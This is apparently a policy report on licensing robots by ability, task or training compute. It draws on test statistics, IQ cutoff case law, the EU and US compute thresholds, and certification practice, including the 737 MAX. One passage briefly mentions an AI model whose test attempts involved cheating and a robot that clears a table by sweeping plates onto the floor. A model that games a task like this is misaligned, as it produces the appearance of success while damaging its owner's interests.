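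Eide and Holt apply the rule to a robot that helps patients move from a bed to a wheelchair. Their draft scheme requires at least 15 simulated events in which the patient loses balance, and the robot must catch the patient every time. A robot that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in five. They describe another of their trial numbers as a minimum for a pilot, not a guarantee, and call for monitoring to continue once the robot is in use.

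To show that the robot misses fewer than one fall in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 falls without a miss. If it missed one, they would need about 4,700. Most testers would stage these falls with dummies, which may not fall the way a frightened patient does.

A test that allows a few mistakes can also misclassify robots. Eide and Holt propose that a robot should detect signs of distress in at least 95 percent of 30 staged scenes, which allows one miss. A robot with a true detection rate of 95 percent would fail this test about 45 percent of the time, and a robot with a true rate of 90 percent would pass it about 18 percent of the time. An authority could reduce both errors only by staging more scenes.

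### When raters disagree

Some results need no human judgment. Eide and Holt's scheme limits a robot's force to 50 newtons and its stopping time to 200 milliseconds, and a force sensor and a clock can check these limits. But a person has to judge whether a robot noticed that a patient was upset or explained itself clearly, and two raters may disagree.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. But raters who hardly paid attention would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

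$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave "safe" and "unsafe" in the same proportions but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the two invented tests below, each rater judges the same 100 attempts and answers "safe" in half of the disagreements and "unsafe" in the other half.

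| Test | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many unsafe attempts | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Few unsafe attempts | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

The second result is fair even though the raters agreed 90 percent of the time. They never agreed that any one attempt was unsafe, and the authority cares most about unsafe attempts. Eide and Holt warn that care-robot tests will probably have this problem, because most attempts end safely. They recommend publishing the full table of answers and checking kappa against a second measure when one answer is much more common than the other.

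They propose a minimum kappa of 0.80 for abilities critical to safety and 0.70 for others. For graded scores they use a weighted version, which treats a disagreement between grades 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 4. They apply the minimum to the lower end of the 95 percent range, which is much stricter than applying it to kappa itself. In the first invented test, kappa is 0.80, but its range runs from about 0.68 to 0.92, so the raters would miss both minimums. Nobody has validated these minimums for robots.

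If raters can't agree well enough on an ability, Eide and Holt would remove it from the certificate and control the risk another way, for example by requiring a care worker to be present. This rule is sensible for a pass mark but works less well for a trigger threshold, because the authority still has to decide whether the robot needs a licence.

### One model, two scores

A test score can depend as much on the test harness, the software and rules around the test, as on the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that included OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

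The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, because the standard harness gives no developer special help. A licensing authority instead needs to measure the robot as people will use it, so if buyers get the developer's tools with the robot, the test should include them. Testers should probably use the best set-up an ordinary owner could obtain for the trigger threshold, and they should use the set-up the owner will actually have for the pass mark.

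The same set of attempts can also produce different results under different scoring rules. In 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it scored attempts in which the model cheated in three different ways. A time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete in half its attempts.

Robots can cheat in physical ways. A robot told to clear a table might sweep everything onto the floor. A pass-mark test should count this as a failure, because the owner did not want broken plates. For the trigger threshold, however, a score of zero could be misleading, because a robot that finds a loophole no tester expected may be showing the kind of improvisation the law is meant to detect.

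### Why tests age

A test gets easier once developers know what is in it. Nguyen and colleagues published the demonstrations for their trained tasks, so other researchers can repeat the work, but any company can also train on those tasks. A high score next year will therefore be weaker evidence that a robot can handle an unfamiliar drawer.

A test can also stop distinguishing between models as their scores approach 100 percent. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent with the standard harness. As with other benchmarks, the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from preparing for this kind of puzzle.

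An authority could keep its tasks secret and replace some of them every year. It would then have to show that the new test was as hard as the old one. The standard method is to keep some old tasks in the new test and run a few reference robots, with their software frozen, on both tests. If the reference robots averaged 60 on the old test and 54 on the new one, the new test would be harder, and a limit of 60 would exempt some robots that needed a licence the year before. However, reference robots wear out, and a worn gripper could make the new test look harder than it is.

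IQ tests age in a similar way. In many countries, scores on a given test rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Publishers set the average at 100 when they issue a test, so a person may score about six points higher on a 20-year-old version than on a new one. In American death-penalty cases, some defendants have asked courts to subtract points from scores on old tests, and courts have disagreed about whether to do so.

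### How courts treat an IQ limit

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disability. It left the states to decide who qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). The medical definitions the judges cited had three parts: very low intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before age 18. Many states used an IQ of about 70 as the cutoff for the first part.

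Florida's courts would not hear other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled Florida's rule unconstitutional because an IQ score has a margin of error and experts read it as a range. With a margin of five points, Hall's score meant a range of 66 to 76. When the range includes the limit, the court has to consider other evidence, such as how the person copes with daily life. The majority did not forbid states to use 70 as the limit.

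It also left the width of the range open. If a test's standard error is three points, a score of 75 gives a range of 72 to 78 with one standard error on each side, and 69 to 81 with two. Only the wider range includes 70. A robot statute that required testers to "consider measurement error" would also leave the width open unless it specified a confidence level.

The next problem was how to combine several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had taken five tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) discuss several ways to use them:

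| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Lowest score, minus its standard error of 3 | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

According to Oyez, which summarises Supreme Court cases, Smith's experts considered four of his five scores consistent with mild intellectual disability, while the state's expert placed him just above that range. The trial court called the case close, considered his schooling and everyday abilities as well as his scores, and found that he was intellectually disabled.

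The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should treat multiple scores but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without answering, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. Justice Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, pointed out that all sides accepted there was no single correct method, and that the lower courts had not examined the alternatives.

Justice Alito, one of four dissenters, thought the Court should have given guidance. He listed three reasonable methods: a composite score that accounts for how the tests relate to one another, the median, and an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. He rejected relying on the bottom of the range around the lowest score. If a person takes a test every year at school and scores between 80 and 100 eleven times and 71 once, he argued, common sense suggests that the 71 is a fluke.

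The two justices also disagreed about whether errors tend to lower or raise scores. Alito cited research suggesting that the higher scores are usually more accurate, because tiredness or anxiety can lower a score and little can raise it. Sotomayor cited a professional association's argument that, when all of a person's scores are far below average, the true score may be lower still. Robot testers would have to consider both kinds of error, since a flat battery can lower a score and a lucky arrangement of objects can raise it.

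### A rule for borderline robots

*Hall* suggests that a robot statute should treat scores near the threshold differently from clear ones. If testers make 100 attempts and accept a 5 percent chance of error for a robot whose true rate is exactly 60 percent, the results fall into three groups.

| Successes out of 100 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 51 or fewer | Below the threshold |
| 52 to 68 | Unclear |
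| 69 or more | Above the threshold |

With 1,000 attempts, the unclear group shrinks to robots that score within about 2.5 points of 60 percent. It never disappears, so the law needs a rule for robots still in it.

For the trigger threshold, the safer rule is to require a licence for any robot whose result is unclear. A robot with a true rate of 62 percent would then escape licensing in fewer than 2 percent of 100-attempt tests, instead of 30 percent. This rule burdens the makers of less able robots, because a robot with a true rate of 55 percent would still need a licence about three-quarters of the time. Its maker could pay for more testing, and about 600 attempts would give an 80 percent chance of showing that the robot was below the threshold.

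If it is unclear whether a robot meets the pass mark, it should not get a licence until its maker provides better evidence. In both cases the maker has to resolve the doubt. This seems fair as long as testing costs a small part of what the maker expects to earn, but it could seriously burden a small company with a borderline product.

The statute also needs a rule for repeated tests. If a maker could choose the lowest of three results from 100 attempts each, a robot with a true success rate of 62 percent would get at least one score below 60 percent about two-thirds of the time. If testers combined all 300 attempts, the chance of a score below 60 percent would be about 22 percent. Testers should register every test before it starts and count all the results, unless they can show that something went wrong, such as a broken camera. Combining results doesn't remove a fault that all the tests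 share. The *Hall* majority made the same point about testing people, because a badly designed or badly run test can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

For robots with unclear test results, testers might also look at records of the robot's work in real buildings, including how often a person had to take over. Alito's worry about close cases applies here too, because two paid experts could read the same records differently. Lawmakers could limit this problem by specifying which records count and allowing them only when the test result is unclear.

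The comparison with IQ has limits. A wrong result in a death-penalty case can lead to a person's death, and the Court was enforcing a constitutional right. When an authority wrongly requires a licence for a robot, the maker loses time and money, so it would be odd to give the maker the same benefit of the doubt as a prisoner. Wrongly exempting a robot from licensing could also put a dangerous machine in someone's home.

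Unlike a score of 60 out of 100, an IQ of 70 also shows where someone stands in a population, about two standard deviations below the average. No comparable population of robots exists, and even if one did, a robot's relative score would fall as other robots improved, without the robot becoming any safer.

Robots are easier to test repeatedly than people. A person who took an IQ test 100 times would learn the answers and get tired, but engineers can restore a robot's software to the same state after every attempt and run identical copies side by side. Ten copies could finish 3,700 attempts in about 31 hours. But the result would apply only to the version they tested, and the maker might release a new one the following week.

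## Should the licence depend on ability, task or computing power?

A licensing law would probably work best if it used ability and task together to determine which robots need a licence, and task alone to set how well a robot must perform to get one. Computing power is much easier to measure than ability, but it is a poor guide to what a robot can do. Lawmakers have still used it more than the other two. The EU and several US states regulate AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. Britain has a task-based test for self-driving cars, while licensing by ability exists mainly in proposals.

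### Ability

A general-purpose robot has no fixed job when it leaves the factory. Its buyer may have it stack shelves this month and look after a parent the next, so an authority examining it before sale can only test its abilities. This is the main reason to license by ability, and it comes from the debate about advanced AI models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued that licensing developers, as in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing, can prevent damage that fines only punish afterwards. A developer would need permission to release a model widely, and perhaps also to develop it, because staff may use a dangerous model or thieves may steal it before release.

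They would reserve licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules can't control. Most robots would not meet that standard, since a humanoid that drops a patient injures one person. The case for licensing is stronger if 10,000 humanoids share the same software, because a single fault could affect all of them in the same week.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed testing for particular dangerous capabilities, such as designing a biological weapon, rather than scoring general intelligence. They would separately check how reliably the model does what its developer and users intend. For a robot, the dangerous capabilities might be opening locked doors, using power tools or lifting an adult. This list would be easier to defend than "planning", because each capability is linked to a particular kind of injury. It would also move the law some way towards licensing by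 task.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, turned the idea into a complete bill. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) covers permits, monitoring of computer hardware, liability and emergency powers. Zvi, in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary, describes four levels of concern:

| Level of concern | How an AI system gets there | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer than 10²⁴ operations in the final training run | Nothing |
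| Medium | At least 10²⁴ operations | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High | For example, 80% on any one of the listed benchmarks | Stop training and apply for permits |
| Extremely high | Left for a new agency to define | Meet extra requirements, also left to the agency |

At the high level, a developer needs separate permits to own the hardware, train the model, possess the finished model and release it. The 80 percent rule works like a trigger based on a robot's most dangerous ability.

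The rule depends heavily on which benchmarks are on the list. METR uses a similar rule in a template for AI developers' safety frameworks, where a model stays below the threshold only if it falls short on every benchmark. The template gives reference scores for the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o: 91.0 percent on a programming test, 85.7 percent on multiple-choice exam questions, 76.6 percent on maths and 39.0 percent on short factual questions. With a limit of 80 percent, either of the first two tests would have put GPT-4o in the high-concern group a month after the bill came out, but the other two would not have.

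Hardly anyone seems to have applied this kind of licensing to robots. Stanford Law School's post on licensing AI comes closest, but its worked example is medical software. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, self-driving cars, weather forecasting and search engines qualify for an application form of less than two pages. Zvi objects that eligibility for the short form should depend mainly on a system's capabilities, not its intended use. A car's intended use is a fairly good guide to its capabilities, because a car can do little except drive. Intended use is a worse guide for a humanoid robot, since one approved on the short form to stack shelves could also walk into a kitchen and pick up a knife.

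Ability by itself doesn't show how much harm a robot is likely to do. Anderljung and colleagues accept that risk often depends on context. The same humanoid is far more dangerous in a nursery than in a locked warehouse. A defender of ability licensing can reply that the score only has to determine which makers must apply, and that the authority can consider the robot's surroundings when it sets the licence conditions. That is a good reply, but it means that licensing can't depend on ability alone.

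### Computing power

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Lawmakers count it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplications.

| Rule | Limit | What developers above the limit must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
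| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the federal government |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report incidents |

The state laws put their heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A start-up that makes household robots would be exempt from those duties however capable its robots were.

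None of these rules requires a licence. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

Federal practice may be closer to licensing than the statutes are. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, American developers need a kind of permission, but nobody has told them what the threshold is.

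A compute limit is attractive because it is easy to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that developers can estimate compute before training and others can verify it afterwards. Robot testers, by contrast, might need 3,700 attempts to classify a machine close to the threshold.

The same paper describes the main weakness of licensing by compute. Compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a law based on compute controls risk only indirectly. As developers find more efficient methods, they can also train very capable models with less compute than the law specifies.

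In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones. She recommended adjusting the limits as the technology changes and using an index that combines several measures of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute limits as a good first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but argued that regulators should not use compute alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. Their position is closer to Hooker's than it sounds, because Hooker's examples mostly show that a compute limit misses things, which matters less if other tests follow.

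Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by running them for longer on each answer. This computation happens after training, so a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. Hooker's criticism therefore looks stronger now than when she made it. Lawmakers still use compute, perhaps because nobody has offered them another measure that is as easy to check.

Legislators have tried to correct the faults of a computing-power threshold. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* expected to perform as well as such a model had in 2024, so it would have covered efficient small models. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *and* at a cost of over $100 million, so it would have exempted large models once computing became cheap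 enough to bring their training below that cost.

The EU's rule is closer to the early wording. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", but the Commission can designate a model below that threshold after considering its benchmark results, number of users and other criteria.

### Why a robot's own model may escape

A robot's controller often has to be small. Perlo and colleagues list limited battery capacity and on-device processing power among the constraints on embodied AI. A large network may be too slow or use too much electricity to run on the robot. A small network also usually takes far less computing to train.

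A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data from which the model learns. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to correct the model. Suppose a company builds a robot controller with 3 billion parameters and trains it on 3 trillion tokens, including the text and images its underlying model learned from:

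$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{12}) = 5.4 \times 10^{22}$$

This is about 1/185 of the EU's limit and 1/1,850 of the American states' limit. Yet a small model trained on the right movements can perform them very well, as some of the specialised models did in the RoboColosseum tests.

Lawmakers could count more of the computing behind a small model. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other later modifications as well as for the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025). The New York bill, as it stood in October 2025, also covered smaller models made from large ones by distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's outputs. A similar clause could cover a robot controller that had learned from a model such as GPT-6 Astra, but it would not cover one that had learned from recordings of people at work.

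Another option is to set a lower computing limit for models trained on robot data, as Biden's order did for biological models, whose limit was a thousand times lower than the general one. The controller in the example would still fall below a limit of 10²³ operations. A limit of 10²² would cover it, along with many harmless controllers, and there is no obvious reason to think that robots become dangerous at that point.

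Conversely, a robot may rent a model far above the limit over the internet, but the legal duties fall on the model's developer, who may never have seen the robot. The developer can publish an excellent safety framework without anyone checking whether the robot's arms are strong enough to hold a patient.

### The American limit on exported computers

The US government tried for decades to keep a performance limit up to date. It required licences to export powerful computers, and from the early 1990s it measured them by Composite Theoretical Performance. This formula combined the speeds of a machine's processors into one number, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

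In 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials raised the limit repeatedly. By 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS for those countries, 95 times the 1996 limit.

Even with a higher limit, the formula had become a poor guide to what newer machines could do. Buyers could also build a cluster from many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence. In 2006, the Commerce Department replaced the formula with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts high-precision calculations and gives more weight to vector processors, a type common in some supercomputers. The first limit under this measure was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), and officials have raised that several times too.

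When the government began restricting AI chips in 2022, it used another measure, based on a chip's processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. It revised that test a year later, after chipmakers had designed products that fell just below its limits.

A robot law would need the same kind of maintenance, but the limit should not automatically rise as robots improve. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability is dangerous only if it adds to the harm people could already do without it. That test makes sense for export controls, because refusing to sell a computer achieves little when the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. It doesn't apply to accidents, because a humanoid that scores 60 is just as likely to drop a patient after its competitors reach 80.

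### Task

Lawmakers can license a machine for a job without measuring its intelligence, as they did in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and conditions its maker intends it for. Ministers must also issue safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

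The Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. Perlo and colleagues consider this a helpful precedent for other robots, but point out that it was easier to introduce for cars because it built on existing motoring law. British courts have long judged drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver, but they have no such standard for tidying a kitchen.

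For some jobs, the standard could be a trained worker's performance, although proving that a robot meets it might take a long time. Suppose trained care workers drop one patient in every 10,000 lifts. By the rule of three, a robot would have to complete about 30,000 lifts without a drop before testers could be 95 percent confident that it was at least as safe. A shorter test would have to measure things that predict a drop, such as how quickly the robot detects that a patient is losing balance.

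Perlo and colleagues recommend that certification vary with risk, which they say depends on the robot's capabilities and the sensitivity of its surroundings. A robotic children's toy and a self-driving limousine, for example, should face different tests and thresholds. Makers would have to state where a robot is designed to operate, and lawmakers could then restrict it to those places. The EU's Machinery Regulation similarly bars the machines it covers from acting "beyond [their] defined task and movement space".

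### Permission for one robot, one task and one site

Eide and Holt take licensing by task further. Their ARC framework has three stages:

1. An AI laboratory or a benchmark group tests whether the model respects physical safety limits.
2. An independent body tests the complete robot with CRAB, a set of eight abilities. CRAB-H is the version for healthcare.
3. The care home or other site operator grants permission under a scheme called LEA, short for Levels of Earned Autonomy.

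An LEA permission covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. The same humanoid could therefore be allowed to work alone in a warehouse but only under supervision in a care home. Good results in a care home wouldn't count towards permission to work in a private house, which LEA places in a separate class.

LEA gives robots less independence as their contact with people becomes more intimate. If a robot physically helps someone to move, a person must supervise it live. If it takes part in clinical care, it may only assist a health worker, who remains responsible for what happens. LEA has a level for robots that work anywhere without supervision, but no robot can qualify for it because Eide and Holt think the evidence can't yet support it.

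Robots start with a provisional permission. To deliver meals with less supervision, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, among other conditions. That limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions happen independently, a robot whose true intervention rate is four times the limit would still pass about 9 percent of the time, and one whose true rate is exactly at the limit would fail about 26 percent of the time. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as informed proposals that they have not validated.

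Their meal-delivery example shows why they don't rely on averages. An imaginary robot averages 857, apparently out of 1,000, with its scores for obeying safety limits and explaining its decisions counted twice. It scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750, so it gets only conditional approval. It may begin work under supervision, but it can't earn more independence until that score reaches 750.

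### The wheelchair test

For riskier work, CRAB-H has task profiles, which list what any robot must show before it may do a particular job. Eide and Holt wrote one for moving a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. It applies to patients who weigh between 40 and 120 kilograms and can communicate consent, on a floor that isn't slippery, with the wheelchair no more than 1.5 metres away.

| Ability | What the robot must do | Minimum evidence |
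|---|---|---|
| Force control | React within 200 milliseconds if the force differs from the plan by more than 15%, and stop if an unexpected force exceeds 50 newtons | 20 transfers |
| Fall detection | Start to support the patient within 150 milliseconds of a tilt of more than 8 degrees from the planned path | 15 staged losses of balance |
| Distress detection | Pause within 500 milliseconds and detect at least 95% of signals | 30 staged scenes |
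| Positioning | Place the patient within 50 millimetres and 5 degrees of the target | 20 transfers |
| Consent | Get clear consent before starting and again at each stage | 25 interactions |

The robot has to meet all five requirements. In one example, an imaginary robot meets those for force, distress, positioning and consent but reaches only level 2 of 4 in fall detection, where the profile requires level 4. It fails, and its maker has to redesign the fall detection and try again.

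Capable robots can also fail under this rule. If a robot has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59 percent of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Each extra requirement lowers that chance, so a profile should include only the abilities that the task needs.

Dignity would be a sixth requirement, but Eide and Holt use it as their example of an ability that raters can't agree on. The care home would have to protect dignity through written policies and human supervision.

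These proposals are better treated as an illustration of the approach than as evidence that it works. Wybe Labs has a commercial interest in them, they have not been peer reviewed, and nobody has used the wheelchair profile to certify a robot. Eide and Holt say they chose the eight abilities partly by analysing accidents, but they haven't published the accident records. They also call the figures on rater disagreement a supposition in one place and attribute them to a pilot study in another.

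A robot needs force control and positioning to do the job, though these are hardly cognitive abilities. Lawmakers who base the licence on the task therefore have little reason to care whether a requirement counts as intelligence.

### The limits of licensing by task

A general-purpose robot might do hundreds of things, and nobody can write a profile for each. Eide and Holt themselves say that a healthcare institution carries out hundreds of distinct activities a day. An authority could instead group tasks by how close the robot's contact with people is and where it works. LEA has four classes of contact and three of environment, giving 12 combinations. Fetching a blanket and fetching a newspaper would then need the same permission.

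Even with grouping, a permission doesn't change what the robot is able to do. A humanoid permitted to carry meals may still be strong enough to lift a person, and it may try if that person asks. A welding arm can't take on other tasks in this way, which is why task rules have worked reasonably well for older machines.

The reply is to test whether the robot does only what it is permitted to do. In CRAB, this is part of the ability to obey safety limits. If a resident asks for insulin, for example, the robot should recognise that it may not give out medicine, decline politely, call a nurse and record the request. So even a robot allowed to do only simple jobs may need considerable cognitive ability to know when to refuse.

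### One humanoid, two jobs

Suppose a care home buys the first section's warehouse humanoid, which has an average score of 60. The home wants it to carry meals but could also use it to lift patients. The requirements below are invented.

| Ability | Robot's score | Needed to carry meals | Needed to lift patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Planning | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Physical execution | 55 | 50 | 80 |
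| Interaction | 55 | 55 | 70 |

If the licence depends only on ability, the humanoid needs one for either job, and the authority has to choose a single pass mark for both. If it requires 50 on every ability, the robot is allowed to lift patients with an execution score 25 points below what the job needs. If it requires 80 for execution, the robot isn't allowed to carry soup either.

Under a compute limit, the result depends on which model controls the robot. If the humanoid runs on a small model on board, it probably falls below both the European and the American limits. If it uses a frontier model in the cloud, the model's developer has legal duties, but they are the same whether the robot is handling soup or patients.

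Under a task licence, the humanoid may carry meals but not lift patients. This is the most sensible of the three results, but the robot is still strong, and the many people in the building might ask it for help that its licence doesn't allow.

### A combined design

Lawmakers could use each measure for what it does best. A robot would need a licence if it passed an ability threshold or if its task was dangerous enough:

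$$\text{licence required if } S_{\text{planning}} \geq 60 \ \text{ or } \ t \in H$$

Here $t$ is the task and $H$ is a list of high-risk tasks, such as physically helping patients. The rule uses "or" because, if the law required both conditions, a robot that planned badly could lift patients without a licence. Robots below a set weight and force, such as the desktop companion, could remain exempt from the ability condition.

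The authority would then grant permission for each group of tasks separately:

$$\text{task } t \text{ permitted if } S_i \geq r_{i,t} \text{ for every } i \in N_t$$

$N_t$ is the list of abilities that the task needs, and $r_{i,t}$ is the minimum score for each. The humanoid needs a licence because its planning score is 60. It may carry meals because it meets all four minimums for that task in the table, but it may not lift patients because it misses two of the minimums for lifting. For any job near people, the list should also include the ability to stay within the permitted tasks.

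Compute could serve as an early warning. Developers of large models intended for robots would notify the authority before training, giving it time to prepare suitable tests. A low compute figure would not exempt anyone. If the notices did not help predict the robots' test results, lawmakers could drop them without changing the rest of the scheme.

Requiring a separate permission for every robot at every site would be expensive. If a company wanted three humanoids in each of 100 care homes to do two kinds of work, it would need 600 permissions under Eide and Holt's approach. An authority could instead approve the model once for each kind of work, which would take two full assessments. Each home could then do a shorter check of its own floors, lighting and staffing for each kind of work, making 200 local checks in total.

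The licence would also have to cover emergencies. Suppose a resident starts to fall while the humanoid is delivering lunch. Under LEA's general procedure for unexpected events, the robot secures what it is holding, announces the problem, moves to a safe position, calls the responsible person and waits. That is sensible if a trolley blocks the corridor, but here the robot could back away from someone who needed its support. If it grabbed the resident without having passed the lifting test, it might prevent a broken hip or cause one. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a robot that hasn't passed that test should step in, and test whether it follows that rule.

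## Who certifies the robot, and what happens when its software changes?

In the European Union, most robot makers may check their own machines and declare them safe. From 20 January 2027, an outside body must check a machine if self-evolving software performs one of its safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes close. Neither route includes a test of cognitive ability. Under EU law, a software update the maker planned is not a substantial modification, even if it makes the robot far more capable. A licence based on ability would therefore need its own rule for updates.

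### The maker, a private body or the state

Under the imagined statute, someone has to run the test and sign the result. The three main candidates have different weaknesses.

| Tester | Cost | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Lowest, with no waiting time | Knows the robot best, but may share its designers' blind spots | Loses sales if the robot gets the wrong score |
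| A private outside body | Fees and some delay | Sees many makers' robots, but has to learn each one | Usually depends on makers for its income |
| A state examiner | Public money or fees, and possibly long queues | Has to compete with robot companies for engineers | Has nothing to sell, but may face political pressure |

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), an outside assessor may not design, make, sell, install or maintain the machines it checks, or work as a consultant on them. The pay of its managers and testers may not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results.

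These rules protect the individual tester better than the organisation. The assessor still depends on fees from makers, and a maker that finds one assessor too strict can take its next robot to another.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that a factory was just within the legal limit when it was well above it. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

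A robot authority could copy this design. Makers would pay into a fund, the authority would choose the laboratory, and a second laboratory would repeat some of the tests. If the first laboratory falsified 20 tests and the second repeated a random 5 percent of all tests, it would have about a 64 percent chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

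Aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft, although Eide and Holt propose aircraft certification as a model for robots partly because, in their view, the manufacturer does not perform it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the US, lets selected Boeing employees check much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. It does this because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft and the FAA has too few people to examine every part.

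The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any pilot action. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the smaller movement.

False sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. A US House committee reported in 2020 that 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA had felt undue pressure, according to an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who could do these checks.

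Delegation was one of several causes. The design also depended on a single sensor, and the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But the case shows how a regulator can miss an important change when it relies on the maker to point it out. A robot maker might similarly describe an update as a minor improvement to grasping when it also lets the robot open doors.

### American bills on outside audits

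American state legislators have considered outside checks on AI developers. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns outside audits of AI developers.

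The two Californian proposals fit together fairly well. Legal protection gives developers a reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A register of auditors with a complaints procedure would make leniency riskier. Both proposals cover AI systems generally, so a robot law would still have to specify who tests the body and software together.

### Which machines need an outside assessor in the EU

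The Machinery Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including machines that lack only the software for their intended job. So a maker can't avoid the regulation by selling a humanoid first and installing the software later.

The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. This exclusion probably covers robot vacuum cleaners, and the maker of a home humanoid might argue that its product is a household appliance too.

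If a robot is covered, its category determines who checks it:

| Category | Who checks the machine |
|---|---|
| High-risk list, Part A | Always an outside body |
| High-risk list, Part B | The maker, if it follows EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements; otherwise an outside body |
| Not on the list | The maker |

An outside body can examine one example of a design, and the maker then ensures that every copy matches it. The body can also assess the maker's whole quality system or check a single machine.

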